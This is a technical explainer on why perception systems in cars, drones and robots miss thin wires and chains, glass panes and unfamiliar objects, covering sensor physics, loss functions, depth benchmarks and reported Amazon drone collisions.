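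Feature pyramids, which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017, address the loss of resolution more directly. The coarse maps deep in a network carry context, such as "this is a driveway", and the finer maps near the input carry position. A pyramid enlarges the coarse maps and adds them to the fine ones. In Lin and colleagues' tests on everyday photographs, the share of small objects that the network proposed rose by 12.9 percentage points. A pyramid can't recover detail that none of the maps kept, and the finest map in this design has a stride of 4, at which the chain is still only 0.3 of a cell thick. HRNet, a later design, keeps a branch at a stride of 4 throughout the network, so fine detail never has to pass through a coarse map.

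Finer maps require more computation, because halving the stride quadruples the number of cells. One compromise is to process only part of the image in detail. *UCorr* (Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk, 2025) describes a 2023 system by Chiu and colleagues in which a coarse network picks out regions that may contain wires and a second network examines those patches.

A chain's length also helps. If the chain differs from the tarmac by no more than the random noise in each pixel, one pixel gives almost no evidence. But averaging along all 183 pixels of the chain cuts the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{183}$, or about 13.5, and the line stands out. Early wire detectors also used length. According to Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk, the standard method for years was to detect edges, apply a Hough transform and filter the result. In a Hough transform, each edge pixel votes for every straight line that could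 pass through it, so a long line collects many votes even if it is faint. However, kerbs, road markings and roof edges collect votes too, and a slack wire isn't straight.

### Between the laser beams

A lidar with 128 beams spread over 45 degrees leaves 0.35 degrees between neighbouring beams, which is 18 cm at 30 m. A level chain 2 cm thick can fit between two beams. If the beams had no width, one would hit the chain for only 11% of the chain's possible heights at 30 m and 33% at 10 m.

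Real beams widen with distance. If a beam spreads by 2 milliradians, it is about 6 cm across at 30 m, and the chance that some part of it touches the chain rises to 43%. But most of the light then misses. The chain fills at most two-fifths of the beam, and less if light passes through the links. The echo from an ordinary surface weakens with the square of the distance $r$, but when the target is narrower than the beam, the share of light that hits it shrinks too:

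$$P \propto \frac{1}{r^2}\cdot\frac{t}{\theta r} = \frac{t}{\theta r^3}$$

Here $P$ is the power of the echo, $t$ the thickness of the chain and $\theta$ the spread of the beam. Increasing the distance from 10 m to 30 m weakens the echo from a wall by a factor of 9 and the echo from the chain by a factor of 27.

The part of a lidar pulse that misses a chain produces a second echo from whatever is behind it. A lidar that reports only the strongest echo may then record the background and not the chain. If the two surfaces are less than about a metre apart, the echoes can merge, and the lidar reports a point in the empty space between them.

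Noise filtering may delete the points that do come from the chain. A common filter removes any point that has too few other points within some radius. Suppose the lidar takes a reading every 9 cm along each row at 30 m, and the filter requires five neighbours within 30 cm. A taut chain that happens to lie along a row returns about 33 points, and the filter keeps them. If the chain sags by 20 cm, at least one row is sure to cross it, but that row meets the chain only in two short stretches of four or five points each. No point has five neighbours, so the filter deletes them all.

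A looser filter lets through more returns from rain, dust and insects, which can also be dangerous. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) describes two test crashes in December 2024, in which lidars on Amazon's delivery drones registered rain as the ground. The drones switched off their propellers more than 200 feet up. According to DroneXL, investigators found that a software update had made the sensors more sensitive to rain.

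An upright pole is much easier for lidar to detect. At 30 m, a pole 2 cm thick and 1 m tall crosses five rows of beams. Readings within a row are 9 cm apart and each beam is 6 cm wide, so each row has about an 87% chance of hitting the pole. The points form a vertical stack at a single distance, which neither the ground nor an insect produces. Most poles and bollards are several times thicker, so gaps between the beams are unlikely to be the reason a lidar-equipped car hits one.

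### Why training neglects thin things

Cross-entropy loss averages over all the pixels in an image, so missing the distant chain almost completely adds only about 0.0005 to the loss. As a result, training does very little to correct the error.

IoU, the standard score, has the opposite problem, in that a tiny error over a thin object costs almost everything. Suppose a network draws the chain perfectly but one pixel too low. For a level strip $t$ pixels thick,

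$$\text{IoU} = \frac{t-1}{t+1}$$

This gives about 0.10 for the chain at 30 m. A car at the same distance is about 92 pixels tall and would still score 0.98. People who label images can easily be a pixel off, so even a perfect prediction could score 0.10 against their label.

The simplest remedy is to count each wire pixel more heavily:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[w\,y_i\ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

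Here $y_i$ is 1 for a wire pixel and 0 for any other, $p_i$ is the predicted probability of wire, and $w$ is the extra weight. Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk set $w$ to 20, which raises the distant chain's share of the total weight from 0.01% to only 0.2%. The chain would need a weight of nearly 10,000 to count as much as the rest of the image. But with a weight that large, false alarms are penalized so much less than misses that the network learns to label broad bands over anything resembling a wire as wire.

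Dice loss gets round the imbalance by measuring overlap instead of averaging over pixels:

$$L_{\text{Dice}} = 1 - \frac{2\sum_i p_i y_i}{\sum_i p_i + \sum_i y_i}$$

Missing an object completely now costs 1, whatever its size. But Dice loss is almost as harsh as IoU about small shifts. Boundary loss, from Hoel Kervadec and colleagues (2019), makes the penalty depend on distance:

$$L_B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \phi_i\, p_i$$

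The number $\phi_i$ is the distance from pixel $i$ to the true outline, and is negative inside the object. Marking a pixel one step outside the chain adds 1 to the loss, and marking one twenty steps away adds 20. Boundary loss alone would be nearly useless for the chain at 30 m, because no pixel inside it is more than 0.6 pixels from the outline. Marking the chain correctly therefore reduces the loss very little, and a network that marks nothing scores almost as well as a perfect one. Kervadec and colleagues combine boundary loss with an overlap loss such as Dice for this reason.

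Centreline losses reward a network for keeping a thin object in one piece. Suprosanna Shit and colleagues (2021) developed one, called clDice, for structures such as blood vessels and roads. It reduces the predicted region $P$ and the true region $T$ to their centrelines, $S_P$ and $S_T$, and calculates

$$a = \frac{|S_P \cap T|}{|S_P|}, \qquad b = \frac{|S_T \cap P|}{|S_T|}, \qquad L_{cl} = 1 - \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

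The value $a$ is the share of the predicted centreline that lies inside the true object, and $b$ is the share of the true centreline that the prediction covers. If the predicted chain is one pixel too low, both values are still 1 at 10 m, where the real chain is 3.7 pixels thick. At 30 m both are 0, because the real chain is only 1.2 pixels thick. A centreline loss is therefore useful for objects a few pixels thick, but not for the thinnest ones unless their labels are thickened first.

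These remedies all require labelled wires. Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk found no real aerial images with both wire labels and precise distances, so they trained and tested their drone system on simulated flights. The wires in such images are often a single pixel thick or less. On the test flights, the system found 60.5% of wire pixels, but only 24.7% of the pixels it marked were wire. Its IoU was 0.138, against 0.011 for a classic edge detector. Its area under the curve was 0.989 out of 1, but the researchers warn that this measure can mislead when nearly every pixel is background.

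An IoU of 0.138 probably makes the system look worse than it is. If it had drawn a one-pixel wire three pixels thick, the IoU could not exceed 0.33, yet a drone could still avoid the wire. The 39.5% of wire pixels that the system missed are more worrying. The average doesn't show whether they are gaps in wires it otherwise found, which software could join up, or whole wires, which the drone would fly into.

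### Measuring the distance to a wire

A line in an image is harmless if it is painted on the road, so the car also needs to know how far away the line is. A stereo camera measures distance by comparing two views taken side by side. A point at distance $Z$ shifts between the views by

$$u = \frac{fB}{Z}$$

pixels, where $B$ is the distance between the two cameras, called the baseline, and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With a baseline of 30 cm, the chain shifts by about 18 pixels. The tarmac visible just behind it, 51 m away, shifts by about 11.

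To find the shift, software takes a small patch from the left view and looks for the best match along the same row in the right view. But a level wire runs along that row, so the patch matches about equally well at shifts of 11, 18 or 25 pixels. A pilot's two eyes have the same trouble with level wires. A chain has links to match, but they repeat, so the match can be wrong by one link or several. The patch also includes background. If it is 9 pixels tall, the chain fills only about 14% of it and the tarmac fills the rest, so the software may find the tarmac's shift instead of the chain's. An upright pole avoids the level wire's problem because it shifts across its own width.

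Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Fast, Accurate Thin-Structure Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, detect thin obstacles without training a network. Their software detects edges, including faint ones that connect to stronger ones, and tracks each edge pixel through a video. As a robot drives forward, the image of a level wire shifts across the wire rather than along it, and the software uses this motion parallax to estimate the wire's distance.

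Edges look alike, so false matches are common. For every edge pixel, the software stores an estimate of inverse distance, $d = 1/Z$, together with its variance $\sigma^2$, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. If several edges in the next frame could be the right match, the variance of the new measurement goes up. The software then merges the old and new estimates with a Kalman filter, which in its simplest form is a weighted average:

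$$d = \frac{d_1/\sigma_1^2 + d_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

An ambiguous match barely changes the averaged distance. In the stereo version, matches between the left and right views enter the same average. Points shift sideways between those views, while forward motion usually shifts them in other directions, so one comparison often determines a distance that the other leaves ambiguous. The robot stops if enough edge pixels in the space directly ahead have low variance and have matched across several frames.

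The method needs no object categories, so an edge close to the robot counts as an obstacle whether it belongs to a wire or a cupboard. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 50 labelled frames from ten indoor videos, where it clearly beat a standard stereo matcher and a well-known mapping program. The stereo version ran at 17 frames a second on a slow 1.5 GHz processor. However, the method assumes that nothing in the scene is moving, which rules out most streets. The robot also needed sonar to detect blank walls and glass.

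Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk also use motion, but inside a network that compares features from two consecutive frames, so it can learn that nearby things shift more than distant ones. Even so, its estimates of the distance to wires were wrong by 56% on average, compared with 13% for the image as a whole.

The usual way of training depth networks may explain part of this. Suppose a blended pixel could show either the chain at 30 m or the tarmac at 51 m, and the network's features make the tarmac 60% likely. If the loss is the average absolute error, the best prediction is the median, 51 m, and the chain vanishes from the depth map. If the loss is the squared error, the best prediction is the mean, about 43 m, where there is nothing. *UCorr* is trained partly with absolute error.

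Newer depth models based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, produce one plausible depth map instead of a compromise between several. They should therefore be better at placing a pixel on one surface or the other. *PointDiT* (2026) presents such a model, and its example images show thin structures and transparent objects more clearly than those of earlier models. The paper also reports a boundary F1 score, which combines the share of predicted depth edges that are real with the share of real edges that the model detects. On 913 test images, the best version of PointDiT scored 10.5 out of 100, compared with 9.4 for Depth Pro, 7.4 for *MoGe-2* (2025) and 6.3 for DA3.

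These scores are very low, partly because the measure is strict about position, so an edge one pixel out of place may count as both a false alarm and a miss. The scores also cover the outlines of all objects, most of which are nothing like wires. *PXDepth* (2026) describes preparing the tests by removing edges that border areas where the true depth is missing. Depth sensors often return nothing usable from a thin object, so this step may remove some of the hardest cases.

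*RealOOB* (2026) tested how well six leading depth models locate the boundaries in real scenes where one surface hides another. On the 209 images with measured depth, the models did not recover these boundaries reliably, and the ones whose depth maps looked sharp were not necessarily accurate. A depth map with crisp edges is therefore weak evidence that a car could use it to locate a chain.

### Drones and cables

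Drones encounter more wires than cars do, and many drones are too small to carry much equipment. Kolbeinsson and Mikolajczyk note that adding a lidar makes a drone heavier, more expensive and harder to fly, while nearly all drones already have cameras.

Amazon's MK30 delivery drones had two kinds of collision with obstacles in late 2025. The first involved a crane near Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website, republishes the investigators' account from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The mobile crane arrived at a building site at 5:30 am. At 6:58, Amazon's ground crew made the first of its two daily rooftop scans for obstructions and found none. Workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. At 9:49, a drone on a planned route about 200 feet above the ground hit the boom, which the crane's operator estimated was 197 feet high. The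 weather was clear and calm, with ten miles of visibility. A second drone hit the same crane at 9:58, according to another record on the site.

The crane wasn't a thin obstacle, although its lattice extension was made of narrow bars. The timing shows why a scan made before the crane went up could not protect the drones. It doesn't explain why they failed to avoid the crane on their own, and the record doesn't include what their sensors detected. The second collision suggests that the first did not stop other flights for at least nine minutes.

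In the second kind of collision, an Amazon drone clipped a thin overhead internet cable in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the drone was taking off after delivering a package to a backyard. The drone then made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing". According to Reuters' *FAA probes Amazon after delivery drone snaps internet cable in Texas* (2025), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, opened an investigation, but the NTSB did not. There is therefore no NTSB account to compare with the one for the crane collision.

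A very similar accident followed a year later in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit (Jackson and Cooper, 2026, *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo*). Kimmins (2026), in *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*, reports that the drone clipped a fibre-optic cable as it took off, lost a propeller and hit a neighbour's garage. The customer, Jim Brennan, anticipated the collision: "It's going to come up under that wire. And it did." Amazon told reporters that such incidents are extremely rare and that it makes nearly 6,000 drone deliveries a day. The FAA and the NTSB are investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*.

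Brennan probably saw the cable against the sky, where it was easier to pick out than against the grass, roofs and fences behind it as the drone descended. The drone must have descended below the cable before climbing, so sensors that faced only forwards or down would have had little chance of detecting it on the way up.

Radar that covers every direction is one possible remedy. *Omnidirectional Solid-State mmWave Radar Perception for UAV Power Line Collision Avoidance* (Malleo and Ebeido, 2026) tested a drone with six small radars on a disused power line with wires 10 and 20 mm thick. The forward radar detected the wires from more than 10 m away, which let the drone avoid them at about 10 m/s. The other radars detected them from about 7 m, enough for flight at up to 5 m/s. The drone also avoided a steel wire 1.2 mm thick, which would be less than half a pixel wide in the example camera's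 image from 5 m away.

Malleo and Ebeido found that a radar facing a wire within about 30 degrees of square-on detects roughly the closest point on it. The likely reason is that a smooth metal wire reflects radar waves like a mirror, so the strongest echo comes from the place where the wire lies at right angles to the line of sight. That single point is all the drone needs. At high speed, it brakes if the point lies within a narrow cone ahead of it, whose length is

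$$l = \frac{v^2}{2a} + s$$

Here $v$ is the drone's speed, $a$ its maximum deceleration and $s$ a safety margin. The drone detects a wire at 10 m, so to stop in time from 10 m/s it has to brake at 5 m/s², even with no margin. At lower speeds it steers round the point without having to recognise it as part of a wire.

In one test the drone received only a command to go straight down, and it avoided the power lines by itself as it descended between them. An upward-facing radar might have warned the drones in Waco and Huntington Woods. But these tests used power lines and steel wires, which reflect radar well. Some fibre-optic cables contain little or no metal, and the radar might detect those only from much closer.

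## Transparent and reflective obstacles

A glass door 2 m wide and 2 m high, 10 m ahead of the example camera, fills about 130,000 pixels, more than sixty times as many as the chain at that distance. A perception model can still miss it because most of the light in those pixels comes from whatever is behind the door, which is also why people walk into glass.

### What each sensor measures

At each face of a pane, some of the light reflects and the rest passes through. For light that arrives square-on, the reflected share is

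$$R = \left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^2$$

where $n$, the refractive index, is about 1.5 for window glass. That gives 4% per face, or about 8% for the whole pane. A camera pixel on clean glass therefore records roughly

$$I = 0.92\,B + 0.08\,F$$

where $B$ is the brightness of the scene behind the pane and $F$ is the brightness of whatever the pane mirrors from the camera's side. If the two are equally bright, the reflection makes up 8% of the pixel and is easy to miss. If the scene behind is ten times darker, the reflection makes up nearly half. Reflections also grow with the viewing angle, to about 15% at 60 degrees from the perpendicular and more than half at 80 degrees. A car heading straight for a glass door views it almost square-on, where the glass is hardest to see.

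Motion parallax helps a driver judge how far away a hanging chain is, but it doesn't help much with glass. A corridor behind the pane moves across the view as it would without the glass. A reflection moves as if the mirrored object were behind the pane, as far back as the real one is in front. Only dirt, scratches, stickers and the frame move at a rate that matches the pane's distance. Stereo cameras have the same problem.

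About 92% of a lidar pulse passes through a glass pane and hits the wall behind it. The echo returns through the glass about 85% as strong as it would be without the pane, so the lidar reports an accurate distance to the wall. Software that treats the path of each pulse as empty space will mark the pane's position as free. The other 8% of the pulse reflects off the glass as if from a mirror and usually misses the receiver. For a lidar 5 m away with a lens 5 cm across and a beam that spreads by 2 milliradians, the reflection reaches the lens only if the pulse hits the glass within about 0.2 degrees of the perpendicular, in a patch less than 4 cm across. One or two pulses might hit that patch, and a noise filter would probably delete such isolated points.

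A lidar pulse can bounce off a mirror, hit another object and return by the same route, so the lidar reports a nonexistent object behind the mirror. A polished steel bollard is curved, so it reflects pulses straight back to the sensor only from a narrow vertical strip.

Many indoor robots use depth cameras that project a pattern of infrared dots and calculate distance from where the dots appear. Most of the dots pass through a flat pane and land on the wall behind it. A clear bottle bends their paths so much that the camera calculates a wrong distance or can't match the dots at all. *Diffusion Knows Transparency* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that transparent objects often leave holes in the depth map.

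Other sensors do better, under certain conditions:

- **Ultrasound.** Glass reflects more than 99.9% of the sound that reaches it through air, which is partly why Zhou and colleagues' robot carried sonar. Parking sensors work the same way, but they reach only a few metres, and a slanted pane can deflect the sound away from them.
- **Radar.** At the frequencies that car radars use, a bare pane reflects anything from almost nothing to about half of the signal. The amount depends on its thickness, because the echoes from its two faces can cancel or reinforce each other. The metal coating on many energy-saving windows reflects much more.
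- **Polarisation cameras.** Light that reflects off glass at about 56 degrees from the perpendicular is completely polarised, so a camera with polarising filters can separate it from the background. The effect vanishes when the camera faces the glass square-on. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trans2Occ*, add that high cost limits the use of these cameras.
- **Thermal cameras.** Window glass blocks the long-wave infrared that walls and people give off, so it looks opaque to a thermal camera.

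### Two correct distances for one pixel

Even with better readings, a depth map would miss some information about glass, because it holds only one distance per pixel. A pixel on a glass door might have two correct distances, 2 m for the door and 10 m for the end of the corridor behind it, and recording either one omits the other. The blended pixel at the edge of a chain is a different problem, caused by the network's uncertainty about which of two surfaces to report.

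Bian, Xu and Gao (2026), in *Modeling Depth Ambiguity*, replace the single distance with several candidates, four by default. Each candidate $k$ has a distance $D_k$, a spread $b_k$ and a weight $\pi_k$, and together they give the probability of any distance $D$:

$$p(D) = \sum_{k} \pi_k\,\frac{1}{2b_k}\exp\!\left(-\frac{|D-D_k|}{b_k}\right)$$

The software then outputs the most probable candidate rather than an average. On one set of indoor scenes, this cut the error of points near object edges from 57 to 25 mm. Adding the extra outputs but keeping an ordinary single-distance loss reduced the error only to 50 mm, so most of the gain came from the new loss.

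At an ordinary edge, the weights on the two surfaces must add up to one. Bian and colleagues drop that rule for glass, so the door and the corridor can both have a weight close to one. They trained this version on synthetic images, but in their examples from real photographs it places one surface on the glass and another behind it.

Most depth networks still give one answer, and which surface they report depends on the network. Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *One Scene, Two Depths*, tested this on 3,161 photographs of glass. They marked two points in each and recorded which was nearer, once for the glass and once for the background. In 1,378 photographs the two answers conflict. For example, the left edge of a half-open glass door may be nearer than the right edge, while the room behind is deeper on the left. A single depth map can match only one of the two orders:

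| Depth network | Matches the glass | Matches the background |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V1, large | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| DPT | 10.2% | 89.8% |
| Depth Anything V2, large, outdoor version | 36.2% | 63.8% |
| Depth Anything V2, large, general version | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Depth Pro | 67.6% | 32.4% |
| Depth Anything V2, large, indoor version | 69.6% | 30.4% |

The indoor and outdoor versions of Depth Anything V2 share a design but differ in the data used for their final training. The outdoor version learned from Virtual KITTI, a collection of simulated street scenes. *Seeing and Seeing Through the Glass* (Wen, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) lists Virtual KITTI among the datasets that label glass with the distance of whatever is behind it. The network probably learned this convention, which does little harm for the windows of other cars because the bodywork around them still has the right distance.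 But it would hide a glass barrier across the car's path.

Xu, Xue and colleagues also found that some networks can output the depth of the other surface without any retraining. They ran each photograph through a filter that keeps fine edges and removes areas of even brightness. Given the filtered image, the general version of Depth Anything V2 switched from mostly matching the glass to matching the background in 84.1% of the conflicting cases. Its outputs for the normal and filtered images together got both depth orders right in 52.2% of these cases, compared with 25% for random guesses. The network therefore retains at least some information about both surfaces, and its output format discards part of it. But this method barely works on other networks. The large version of Depth Anything V1 got both orders right in only 10.9% of cases.

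### Labelling glass without measuring it

Models could be trained on the true distance of every surface, but those distances are hard to collect because the lidars and depth cameras that provide them for most datasets fail on glass. Wen, Zuo and colleagues describe several workarounds. Some researchers paint the glass before measuring it, which is slow and works only indoors. Others scan small objects in advance and align the digital models with photographs. For glass walls, one team stuck opaque patches on the surface and interpolated between them, which works only if the wall is flat. Simulated scenes provide exact distances, but someone still has to decide whether to record the distance to the glass or to what is behind it.

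Wen, Zuo and colleagues built their benchmark, LayeredDepth, without measuring distances. It has 1,500 real photographs of transparent objects, in settings from kitchens and laboratories to city streets. They count a new layer wherever a camera ray passes from one material into another. For a glass door, the front face is layer 1, the back face is layer 2 and the wall behind it is layer 3.

People are bad at judging distances in metres but good at telling which of two points is nearer. The researchers therefore drew lines along which depth steadily increases, added points in front of or behind them, and recorded the layer of each line and point. Software then sampled sets of two, three or four points from these marks. The team counted 10.2 million such sets, while the later SeeGroup paper gives 14.2 million. On 30 synthetic images with known distances, the hand-made labels were right 98%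 of the time.

A set of four points counts as correct only if the network puts all four in the right order. Four points have $4! = 24$ possible orders, so random guessing would be right about 4.2% of the time, compared with 50% for a pair.

One of the LayeredDepth benchmark's two tasks covers only the frontmost surface, and the submission rules require the distance to the glass rather than to the background. Depth Anything V2 ordered the points correctly in 70.43% of the four-point sets. Another network, Metric3D V2, improved from 55.14% to 75.20% after further training on simulated scenes with glass, close to the leaderboard's best score for this task, 75.85%. A lack of suitable training examples apparently caused much of the failure, although about a quarter of the orderings are still wrong.

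Wen, Zuo and colleagues also found that single-distance networks tend to switch between layers within the same piece of glass. A planner could therefore receive a depth map that puts parts of a door at 2 m and others at 10 m. This is still better than a depth map that misses the door completely, as long as the planner doesn't discard the near parts as noise.

### SeeGroup and its order-free loss

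To report every surface, a network needs several depth maps and a rule for which surface goes in which map. The simplest rule puts the nearest surface at every pixel in the first map, the next nearest in the second, and so on. But if two panes partly overlap, the first map contains the whole front pane and only the uncovered part of the rear one, with an abrupt jump in depth between them. *SeeGroup* (Wen and Deng, 2026) instead leaves the grouping to the network, which requires a loss that gives the same result whatever order the distances come in.

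For each pixel, the network predicts four peaks along the line of sight. Peak $j$ has a centre $c_j$, the estimated distance of a surface, and a spread $b_j$, which is larger when the network is less certain:

$$L_j(x) = \frac{1}{2b_j}\exp\!\left(-\frac{|x-c_j|}{b_j}\right)$$

At each distance $x$, only the highest peak counts:

$$\Lambda(x) = \max_j L_j(x)$$

The main part of the loss then checks how high this curve is at each true distance $d_i$:

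$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = -\sum_i \ln \Lambda(d_i)$$

As an example, take the true surfaces to be a door at 2 m and a wall at 6 m, and give every peak a spread of 1 m. If the two peaks are centred at 2 m and 6 m, each surface adds $-\ln 0.5$, or about 0.69, to the loss, for a total of 1.39. Swapping the peaks doesn't change the total, because addition gives the same result in any order. A loss that required the nearer surface first would count each swapped peak as 4 m off, even though both distances are correct. If the network instead puts both peaks at the 4 m midpoint, where there is no surface, the loss rises to 5.39.

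This alone would let the network add imaginary surfaces for free. With peaks at 2 m and 6 m in place, another at 10 m doesn't change the loss at all. A second term therefore checks every peak against its nearest true surface:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cov}} = -\sum_j \ln \max_i L_j(d_i)$$

The imaginary surface at 10 m now adds 4.69 to the loss, before multiplying by the weight of 0.1 that Wen and Deng give this term. A spare peak adds least to the loss when it sits on a surface that another peak already marks, and the software later merges peaks that almost coincide. A third term sharpens the details of the depth maps. When the network is in use, the software reads the peaks and sorts them by distance.

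SeeGroup ordered 70.09% of the four-point sets correctly, compared with 61.34% for the best earlier method, which started from the same pretrained network. Most of the gain seems to come from the loss. In tests with a smaller network, replacing the absolute-error term with the two new terms, while keeping the sharpening term, raised the score from 57.00% to 69.03%. A simpler design with a separate output branch for each peak, trained with the same new loss, scored slightly higher overall than SeeGroup's design but much lower on the deepest layers.

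Accuracy on pairs of points, however, hardly improved, from 82.56% to 82.62%, and on pairs in layer 3, often the first object behind the glass, it fell from 72.87% to 69.14%. SeeGroup also sometimes predicts too many surfaces, for example by splitting the back of a bottle in two. An anonymous entry called SurfaceBridge has since overtaken SeeGroup on LayeredDepth's leaderboard, with 72.57% at the start of December 2026. None of these scores measures distance in metres, so they can't show whether a car would brake in time for a glass door.

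### Redrawing the glass, and other approaches

If depth networks work well on opaque objects, another option is to make the glass opaque before the network receives the image. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SeeClear*, do this in four steps:

1. A segmentation network marks the transparent object.
2. A diffusion model repaints it as if it were made of a dull, solid material, with realistic shading.
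3. A small network blends the repainted object into the original photograph.
4. An ordinary depth network estimates distances from the result, without any retraining.

To train the repainting model, the team rendered 66,000 matching scenes, each with a transparent and an opaque version of the same object under the same light. The objects came from only 11 basic 3D models, which the team stretched and lit in different ways.

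Depth Anything V3 and MoGe-2 are much newer than most of the networks in the LayeredDepth tests, but they still fail on transparent surfaces. In the comparisons, they often give glass the depth of the background or a depth between the glass and the background. On real photographs of transparent objects, repainting reduced the typical error on those objects from 56.83 to 26.62 mm for MoGe-2, but only from 24.03 to 21.45 mm for Depth Anything V3. These objects are small and often have a surface close behind them, so missing one completely may add only centimetres of error, while missing a glass door could add 10 m.

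Filling the object with flat colours instead, and combining the results, gave Depth Anything V3 an error of 33.09 mm, which is worse than its error on the unaltered photograph. The depth network evidently relies on shading to estimate shape. The method also depends on its first step, because it cannot repaint a glass door that the segmentation network misses.

*Diffusion Knows Transparency* starts from the observation that video-generating models already produce convincing glass. Xu, Wei and colleagues reasoned that such a model must have learned something about how light bends and reflects. Their system, DKT, keeps an existing video model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights to turn ordinary video into depth video. The training data included 11,000 simulated videos of transparent and shiny objects.

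On real videos of transparent objects, DKT's depth estimates were within 5% of the true distance for 38.17% of pixels, compared with 32.21% for Depth Anything V2. But DKT's root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, was higher, at 14.58 cm against 12.21 cm. A robot arm using DKT's depth maps grasped objects successfully in 73% of attempts on average, compared with 46% using Depth Anything V2 and 38% using the depth camera's readings. On a reflective table, the hardest of the three surfaces, the success rate was 59% with DKT and 18% with the depth camera.

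These results may not carry over to a whole scene. When the SeeClear team tested DKT on other photographs, it was among the best on transparent objects, but its error on everything else was 139.87 mm, compared with 38.78 mm for Depth Anything V3. Wang, He and colleagues attribute this larger error to DKT's tendency to overestimate the distance of backgrounds. A car would be worse off with a system that improves on glass but gets worse on ordinary walls.

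An occupancy grid can represent a glass door more naturally than a depth map, because one cell can hold the door and another the wall behind it. Trans2Occ predicts such a grid from a single image of laboratory glassware and other containers on a table. It divides a space of 1 by 1 by 0.5 m into cells about 1.6 cm wide. Yang and colleagues trained it entirely in simulation, where they know exactly which cells are full.

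On simulated test scenes, the predicted grid's intersection over union (IoU) was 98.80% for the tabletop but only 46.92% for the transparent objects. Part of that gap is probably because the same size of error lowers IoU more for small objects. In real tests, a robot arm using the predicted grid grasped an object in 20 of 35 attempts, twice as many as with raw depth readings and a standard grasping program. The grid can therefore be useful even when it is far from accurate, but results from beakers on a table may not apply to obstacles on a street.

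### Detecting glass, or guessing where it is

SeeClear needs another network to find the glass first, and a planner could also use such a network directly to mark glass as solid. Haiyang Mei and colleagues (2020) collected 3,916 photographs of glass and trained a network to find it by comparing each region with a wide area around it. The network reached an IoU of about 88% on the 936 photographs they kept for testing. *One Scene, Two Depths* reports the same score for that network on 3,161 photographs, but these come from the same collection, so Mei and colleagues had used at least 2,225 of them for training.

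Networks that detect transparent objects rely on several clues. Enze Xie and colleagues (2020) trained one to find the objects' outlines, which for a door or window usually means the frame. Jiaying Lin, Zebang He and Rynson Lau (2021) added reflections, because they found that a network that relied on context alone confused glass with similar-looking things. Lin, Yuen-Hei Yeung and Lau (2022) used the tendency of certain objects to appear together. Windows, for instance, are more often near walls and curtains than near cars and trees.

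That last clue is explicitly about where glass usually is, so it can't distinguish a closed glass door from an open doorway with the same frame, surroundings and view through it. A network that relies on context is likely to label both as glass or both as empty. The first error would make a car stop at an open entrance, and the second would make it drive into a pane. Average IoU is a poor measure of either error, because every photograph in Mei and colleagues' collection contains glass. A better test would score each network on how well it distinguishes photographs of the same doors open and shut.

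A clean pane in front of a bright room adds only a faint reflection to the image, and almost nothing if the camera's side is dark. A network that labels such a pane correctly from one ordinary photograph must be relying largely on the pane's surroundings. People also infer glass from a handle in mid-air, so this isn't necessarily a defect. But the inference fails when a frame holds no glass or a pane has no frame.

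Some researchers have looked for signals from the glass itself. Tao Yan and colleagues (2024) use the faint double image formed by reflections from a pane's two faces. Dong Huo and colleagues (2023) pair an ordinary camera with a thermal one, because a glass door looks solid in the thermal image, unlike an open doorway. At 5 mph, a parking sensor may be enough, because a closed glass door straight ahead returns a strong echo, while an open doorway returns none from the same distance.

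## Unfamiliar objects and the fixed list of categories

A network with a closed set of categories can miss a ladder that has fallen off a van, because it can only assign categories from its list, and "ladder" is rarely on it. This can happen even though the ladder is opaque, wide and full of edges, which should make it easier to detect than a chain or a pane of glass.

### Why a ladder becomes road

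Many street-scene networks learn from Cityscapes, a collection of labelled photographs with 19 categories, including road, car, person, pole and fence. For each pixel, the network calculates a number $z_k$, called a logit, for every category $k$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities always add up to one, with no share for "something else". The table shows made-up logits for a pixel on a ladder and a pixel on ordinary tarmac, from a network with only five categories.

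| | Road | Fence | Pole | Car | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, ladder | 1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| Logit, tarmac | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability, either pixel | 92.8% | 4.6% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The ladder matches every category poorly, but it matches "road" best, so the network labels it road with 93% confidence. The tarmac gets exactly the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and those are the same for both. "Road" is a likely label for a ladder lying flat, since tarmac surrounds it and shows between the rungs.

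Training doesn't correct this, because no pixel in the training data is labeled "none of these". Matthias Hein and colleagues (2019) proved that a common type of network assigns almost 100% confidence to some category for nearly any input far enough from its training data.

The consequences depend on which wrong label the network assigns. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf et al., 2025) shows a chair on a road that a lidar network confidently labelled "other-vehicle". A planner would probably still avoid the chair, since it would avoid a vehicle. If the network had labelled the chair "road", nothing in the label would make the planner stop.

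### How unlabelled objects become background

Detectors, which draw boxes around objects, do have an answer for "none of these". Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, explain that many of them add a background category to the list, so that

$$p_{\text{background}} + \sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k = 1$$

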